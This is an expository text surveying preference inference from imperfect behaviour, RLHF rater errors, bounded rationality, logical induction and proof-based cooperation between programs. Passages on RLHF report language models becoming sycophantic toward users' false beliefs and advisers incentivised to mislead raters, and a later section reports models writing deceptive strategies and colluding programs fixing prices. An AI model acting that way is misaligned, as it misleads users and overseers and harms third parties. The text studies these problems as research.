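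An observer can estimate how deeply someone reasons only in situations where different depths lead to different actions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) examines this requirement for reasoning about other players. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about others, and a level-2 player responds to level 1. In a simple version of a game about dividing items, the level-2 offer is the same as the level-0 offer. Whatever the players' preferences, an observer can't tell from this offer whether the player has thought two levels deep or not at all.

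## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes

Most of the learners described so far could recognise only the shortcomings their programmers had listed, such as false beliefs or planning only a short way ahead. A more ambitious learner would work out, without such a list and from behaviour alone, both what a person wants and how the person falls short of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this is impossible however much behaviour the learner sees, and that preferring simple explanations does not help.

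### Two unknowns and one observation

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any pair (p, R) that produces exactly this policy is *compatible* with the person's behaviour.

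Even a learner that already knows the person's policy π perfectly, and so can predict everything the person would do, cannot rule out any reward function. By Theorem 1, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. If the household robot's owner drinks coffee each morning, the owner may love coffee, hate it or care only about the garden, because each of these reward functions has a planner that would make the owner drink coffee.

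Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a learner can ignore the difference. Some reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another, and a learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. But observing more environments may not help when the planner is unknown.

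The robot could try to play safe by limiting its *regret*, which is the difference between the most value it could have produced under the owner's true reward function and the value it did produce. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which implies that whatever the robot does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose one drink is worth 1 and the other −1, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it always serves coffee, its regret per morning is 0 if coffee is the better drink and 2 if tea is. If it alternates between them, its average regret is 1 in both cases. The two regrets always add up to 2, because the robot loses under one reward function whatever it gains under the other, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

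This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't give its probability. To calculate that, the learner would need to know how likely each planner is, which it cannot learn from π.

### Three simple explanations of a cup of coffee

A planner that ignores its reward function seems contrived, so one might tell the learner to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A preference for short programs is the usual way around impossibility theorems of this kind. Here it fails, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest. They call these pairs *degenerate*:

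| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What the owner seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: drinks coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Anything but coffee |

The greedy explanation's reward function gives 1 to whatever the owner does in any situation. This looks sensible for coffee, but the function also gives 1 to burning the toast and leaving the keys inside, so under this explanation the owner never makes a mistake.

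Each of these pairs can be written as a program for the owner's behaviour with a few symbols added. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program, because adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any pair into a program for the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program takes a million bits, the extra instruction takes 20, and turning the program into a degenerate pair takes 50. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,980 bits and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,050, so they are at most 70 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

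### Two minus signs

Even if a learner ruled out these three pairs by name, it could not tell from behaviour alone whether the owner's reward function was R or −R. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. An owner who imperfectly pursues warmth, company and coffee therefore behaves exactly like one who tries to avoid all three and fails in a corresponding way. Reversing both signs adds only a few symbols to a description, so even a perfect description of the owner has an almost equally simple counterpart with the opposite goals.

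Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, and her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

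A difference of a few symbols can still matter to a learner that favours short programs. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a difference of ten bits makes one sign about a thousand times as likely as the other. But a difference this small may depend on the programming language, in which case it is not evidence about the owner.

### What the argument depends on

Anyone could design a programming language in which the correct pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. A preference for short programs would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. Complexities measured in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a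 sign are short. They note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. If programs also have to run fast, the indifferent planner does well, because it takes about as long to run as the behaviour alone. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent planner's zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. A rule that the planner and reward function must be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around it by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

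The least secure step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how large such effects are. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that people have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

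This is good evidence that a reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the shortest program for the owner's behaviour works by representing the owner's goals and flawed planning, the reasonable pair could be as short as any other. The paper's best argument against this is that a reasonable pair also determines how far each action falls short of the owner's goals. In the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is the same at every step. Unless a short calculation can extract it from behaviour, a reasonable pair needs extra bits to encode it. Nobody has found such a calculation, which suggests that none exists but doesn't prove it. The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

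### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what kinds of goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. For example, a programmer could specify that paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number is a mistake, but paying more because it tastes better is not. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises.

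Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and a learner has to decide whether to treat it as sincere.

The impossibility result applies to people too, yet they constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine could use these assumptions too, and Evans and colleagues in effect drew on them when they compared their model with human judges. But people disagree about some cases, and the order of questions can change how they describe their own values. Programmers would still have to decide whose judgements to use and when to ask for them.

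According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong's later research agenda leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI. People supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences into a utility function.

Looking inside the person might also help. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and so tell whether she wanted the money or Bob. This requires knowing what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

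### Learning the planner from known goals

The learner could instead use tasks with known goals to work out how people plan, as Reddy and colleagues did for false beliefs about how actions work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned optimally. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, were short-sighted, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types was simulated with and without softmax noise, making twelve in all.

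They used a neural network whose structure resembles a standard planning algorithm as the planner. They trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained another 1,000 policies. A second method used no known rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

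The researchers scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

| Method | Average over all twelve types |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are optimal apart from softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
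| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without an assumption about people's competence, the learner found rewards that were almost worthless, yet it predicted behaviour better than the version that started near optimal. For people who planned optimally, it predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the other version. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worse rewards.

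Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When the simulated people were optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the planner learned from known rewards. Their figures support this conclusion mainly for people without noise. The exact algorithm recovered only 9% when the people's only flaw was softmax noise. Its average over all twelve types was 72%, lower than that of either successful learning method.

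The mazes were also only a mild test of bias. The exact algorithm did not account for discounting but still recovered at least 96% from both types of hyperbolic discounter when they acted without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, which is nearly all a helper needs to know in such a maze.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an approximate planner. For every type of person in the same mazes, it matched or beat the method that learned a planner from known rewards. In one task with a simulated robot arm, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90%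 for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrator made no progress.

The method worked better with consistent errors than with random ones. If a demonstrator always reaches for the mirror image of the target, a learner that is given the targets in the training tasks can discover the rule and reverse it. Knowing the goals in the training tasks therefore solves the problem of the two minus signs. But this works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the new tasks as in the training tasks, and if someone knows what the people in the training tasks wanted. The second condition is easy to meet in a simulation but not for the smoker.

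### A known bias can still hide the goal

A learner that knows the planner perfectly may still be unable to infer a person's goals from behaviour. The ambiguity that Skalse and Abate found in the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters remains even if the learner knows exactly how a person discounts and how noisy their choices are.

In one example, a person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can exercise or go home, and exercising brings benefits one step later. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. Outcomes d steps away are multiplied by 1/(1 + d), so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, and a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

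Now consider someone who likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it:

| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted value of buying and exercising | 13 | 0 |
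| Undiscounted value of buying and going home | −1 | 1 |

With softmax choice and α = 1, both people buy the membership 73% of the time and then exercise 27% of the time, so an observer cannot tell them apart from these choices, however many are recorded. One of them should exercise and the other should go home, according to their undiscounted preferences.

The ambiguity also exists for exponential discounters, but there it can be harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines their rewards only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state. Changing the potential moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which plan is best, as long as the helper discounts at the same rate as the person. A helper meant to correct hyperbolic discounting has to discount differently from the person, so the shifts in reward no longer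 cancel out and the choice of potential can change which plan is best.

Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to nearly all environments in which every run has a limited length. It guarantees only that a rival reward function exists, and that function may be far-fetched. A learner could reject the second column because few people value a membership they don't use, but this too is an assumption about what people want. Further observation can also help, because if the gym closed, the first person would usually refuse a membership and the second would usually still buy one. But when the planner is also unknown, a new planner could explain this difference away.

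### When raters share a mistake

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model assumes softmax choice between the two answers, so it treats any regular pattern in the ratings as a preference.

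Random errors do limited harm. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped preferred and rejected answers in a common dataset. It had to swap 16% of the pairs for one reward model and 33% for another to halve the average gap between the two answers' scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that systematic errors are different because a reward model is likely to learn them. If the raters' condition shifts their preference for some type of answer from 50% to 53% across many similar questions, that type of answer gains a consistent advantage.

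Training can then magnify the advantage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why language models often agree more with users' false beliefs after this training. Suppose 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it. The reward model will score agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The idealised form of training that they analyse multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(β × 0.41), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With β = 5, a model that agreed with 30% of such mistakes before training will agree with 76% afterwards, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement.

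A majority for agreement isn't enough to produce this effect. When training pressure is weak, the result depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training reduces agreement.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also repeatedly sampled several answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples rose, agreement became more common on the questions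 where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the rest.

They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example above, that penalty is 0.41. Applying it requires reliably detecting agreement and knowing that the user is wrong, which is feasible for many facts but harder for matters of taste. According to earlier research described in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), language models' writing is less varied partly because raters like familiar text. Raters may be using familiarity as a shortcut that they would disown, or they may really enjoy familiar text, and their choices would look the same either way.

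Estimating how many ratings are wrong requires a similar judgement about what the correct label would have been. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of the labels in one common dataset are noisy, 39% in another and 48% in a third.

Raters can also be misinformed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. For example, a rater who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer it to take a long detour around a cliff, even if the robot could safely walk along the edge. A reward model that ignores this belief may learn that detours are good in themselves.

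Some researchers have changed how people give ratings instead of modelling their errors. *RLHS* (2025) found that people who rate an AI adviser immediately after a conversation often misjudge how useful it was, which gives the AI an incentive to mislead them. It proposes simulating what would happen after the person acted on the advice, and asking for a rating only then. This assumes that people's judgements in hindsight are better, a normative assumption that is easier to defend when the advice led to a bad purchase than when it changed the person's tastes.

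*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught people to compare paths through a grid the way the learning algorithm assumed they would. When the researchers taught people to judge a path by how far it fell short of the best possible choices, the algorithm more often inferred rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour. Such training can reduce the mismatch between how raters judge and how the algorithm assumes they judge, but its designers must first decide what a good comparison looks like.

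## Machines with limited computation that reason about themselves and each other

Like the chess player who misses a five-move win, a machine that infers people's goals has limited time and memory. Researchers have tried to define good reasoning within such limits, including the hard case of a machine reasoning about another program or itself.

### The best program for the hardware

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian point out that outside trivial environments no program can always take the best action, because working out which action is best takes time. Much AI research had settled for programs that eventually find the right action, such as a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead choose the best calculations to do before each move, but that choice also requires calculation and is often harder than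 choosing the move.

Their alternative, *bounded optimality*, applies the standard to programs instead of actions. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest V(l, M, E) of all programs that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess against grandmasters, but nobody knows which one.

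Russell and Subramanian did find the best programs for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. Suppose a machine has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. It has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest procedure. But if the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and running several procedures in turn does no better. The best program also depends on the hardware. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest procedure would average 0.455 and the middle one 0.375.

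### Facts that nobody has worked out yet

A bounded machine is often uncertain about things that follow from what it already knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe someone who knows which program a computer is running but not what it will output. The output may depend on a coin toss the person hasn't seen, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the person hasn't calculated. The first kind of uncertainty is empirical, and removing it requires observation. The second is *logical uncertainty*, which thinking alone can remove.

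Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact 7. A mathematical truth follows logically from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. An agent that follows the rule must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its knowledge.

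This makes the theory unhelpful for some simple decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a choice between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, an agent should calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. To anyone who can't predict the digit, the bet seems to be worth 0.5, so the sensible choice is the certain 0.6.

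### Trusting a program without running it

Logical uncertainty matters for safety when a machine builds a successor or deals with a copy of itself. The machine might need to know, for example, whether the successor would still shut down on request. It can't find out by running the successor in full, because the successor may face too many situations to test and may think for longer than the machine has time for.

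The machine could try to prove that its successor will act well. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, using the same rules of proof as the original machine. The original would then need to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. By this theorem, if a proof system that can handle arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The original machine therefore cannot prove that a safety proof for an action would be reliable unless it can already prove the action safe. If it could prove that proofs of every statement were reliable, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

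### Two programs that read each other's code

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found a constructive use for the theorem. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

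Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once. Limits on the players can change such predictions. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that when the game is played a fixed number of times, players with unlimited reasoning defect in every round, but an almost fully cooperative outcome is stable if each player has a small enough memory.

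Critch studied a single game between programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One simple program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies earn 2 each, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium* in 2004. But if one player adds a comment to the code or writes it in another language, both programs defect.

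A more flexible program could run its opponent's code and do whatever the opponent does. When two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end. If the programs have a time limit and defect when they reach it, both defect.

Critch's *FairBot* instead searches all proofs of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can defect and leave FairBot with 0 unless the proof system can prove something false. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although one would expect both searches to fail, since each program's cooperation seems to depend on first proving the other's. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none had at first given a correct answer with a valid argument.

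### Why both searches succeed

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if ψ is provable, then P is true". Suppose the system can prove ψ. It can then also prove that ψ is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, and the two results together give P. So if ψ is provable, P is provable too. The theorem assumes that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", so if ψ is provable, P is true. This is ψ itself, so the system has proved ψ, and P follows.

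Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that depends on k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The limit f(k) has to be large enough to fit the steps of the argument. Writing k takes about log k characters, and proving that a proof exists may take more characters than the proof itself. Critch expects the two proofs' lengths to be roughly proportional in a well-designed system, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

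The cooperation of two FairBots follows in four steps:

1. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this for every k from FairBot's code.
3. This is what the bounded theorem assumes, with f(k) = k. The system can therefore prove p(k) for every k above some threshold.
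4. That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a fixed number of characters and about log k more. For large k the result is shorter than k characters, so both programs find it.

Neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The only payoff above 2 is 3, which requires FairBot to cooperate with a program that defects.

Critch argues that this is a problem for *causal decision theory*, which rates an action by its effects. FairBot's choice depends on the code it has read, and no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. But if the two programs run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, printing "defect" has no effect on what the other program prints, so defecting seems better when judged by its effects.

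### What the cooperation theorem requires

Critch's main theorem also covers programs that aren't copies of each other. It applies to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that their opponent will cooperate. The maximum proof length must be k plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If the length of a proof about another proof grows in proportion to the length of the original, an allowance of seven times the square of the code's length is enough, or 7 million characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code. Each pair of programs has a threshold, and they cooperate if both their limits exceed it.

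Both programs must use the same proof system and see the code that the other will run. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold, and it limits the length of proofs rather than the time spent looking for them. Even with an alphabet of ten characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, so trying every string is impractical. Earlier agents of this kind searched through proofs of unlimited length and could not run on any computer. Critch's could run in principle, but a practical version would need a much better way to find the proof.

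Later work also assumes large limits. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out how eight programs fare against one another when all have the same limit on proof length, and which of them players would choose in equilibrium. Its table of outcomes holds for every sufficiently large limit.

Language models can play such games without searching for proofs, because they can read and write code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cooperation can also harm other people, for example if two shops' pricing programs cooperate to keep prices high.

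### Beliefs as market prices

A machine often has to act before anyone can prove the relevant facts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore studied how a machine could assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

The machine's probabilities serve as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The machine's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. A separate, slower process publishes theorems as it proves them. Traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. The time each trader may spend on its calculations can grow from day to day, but only as a polynomial in the number of the day, such as n² on day n.

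Suppose the machine always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. When the theorem appears on day t, every share becomes worth $1. From then on the trader makes 50 cents a day, although it never had more than t/2 dollars at risk. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The machine is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader of this kind can exploit it.

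A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. Once the other process proves that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

An old argument for probability theory is that anyone whose beliefs break its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In that argument, a bookmaker can beat an agent just by knowing a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion relaxes the argument's standard by requiring the agent to withstand only betting strategies that an efficient program can produce.

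"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single trader, giving each a budget and less weight to those later in its list. On day n it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. These gains never add up to more than $1, so neither the combined trader nor any trader in it can exploit the market. Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond to prices continuously, without sudden jumps from buying to selling.

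### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor recognises patterns before it can check them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run for each new input. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the statement that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program to confirm the statement would take until long after day n. If the probability didn't approach 1, a trader could keep buying shares in these statements at low prices and profit when they were proved. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being 7.

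It also forms reasonable beliefs about itself. Consider the statement "on day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true and traders will buy. Otherwise the statement is false and they will sell. The price approaches 80 cents as n grows, and gets so close that traders can't tell which side it is on.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. If it assumes that it will later find a statement more than 95% likely, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%, even if it would otherwise consider the statement unlikely. The precise theorem allows for paradoxical statements like the one about 80 cents. Löb's theorem rules out a comparable form of self-trust for a machine that relies on proof alone. But the inductor's trust covers only the accuracy of its own later beliefs, and a successor might have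 a different design or different goals.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". The algorithm finds prices by trying one list of them after another and checking each list against every combination of true and false for the traded statements. With 30 statements, that is about a billion combinations for each list.

The guarantees also have no usable deadline, because no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation it needs for a task. Both would help predict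 what a real machine can do.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor doesn't decide what to do, or even which question to think about next. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that using the inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility fails because an agent would have to judge what would happen if it took actions it isn't going to take.

They illustrate the difficulty with an offer that depends on the agent's own choice. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knows every logical consequence knows what it will choose, but it can never choose the better option, because B is worth more if it will choose A, and A is worth more if it will choose B.

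Oesterheld and colleagues instead define rationality for an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns only from the rewards it receives. The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
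- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose the agent faces the offer repeatedly, and one hypothesis always recommends A and promises 0.5. The promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that, it must estimate at least 0.5, and by the first condition it must also earn that much on average. Since B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must almost always choose A. By similar reasoning, it learns to value unpredictable digits of π at their average.

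One can build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, but small regular allowances let it bid again, so the agent never stops testing it. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. Its guarantees, like the logical inductor's, hold only in the long run. The agent considers only the reward from the current decision, even if its choice affects later ones.

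Russell and Subramanian's standard applies from the first decision, but designers have to find the best program themselves, which is usually very hard. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method for building their agents, but the agents may behave badly for a while.

Their theory also allows cooperation without proofs about code. Two of these agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can settle into mutual cooperation, even though each tries to maximise only its current reward. Many standard learning methods always end in defection, because they compare each choice with what the alternative would have earned against the same move by the other player. These agents judge a recommendation only by what happened when they followed it, so if the other player also tends to defect in the rounds when they defect, defecting earns 1 and looks worse than cooperating. The agents can also come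 arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than the 1 it could guarantee itself by defecting, including patterns in which they cooperate only occasionally.
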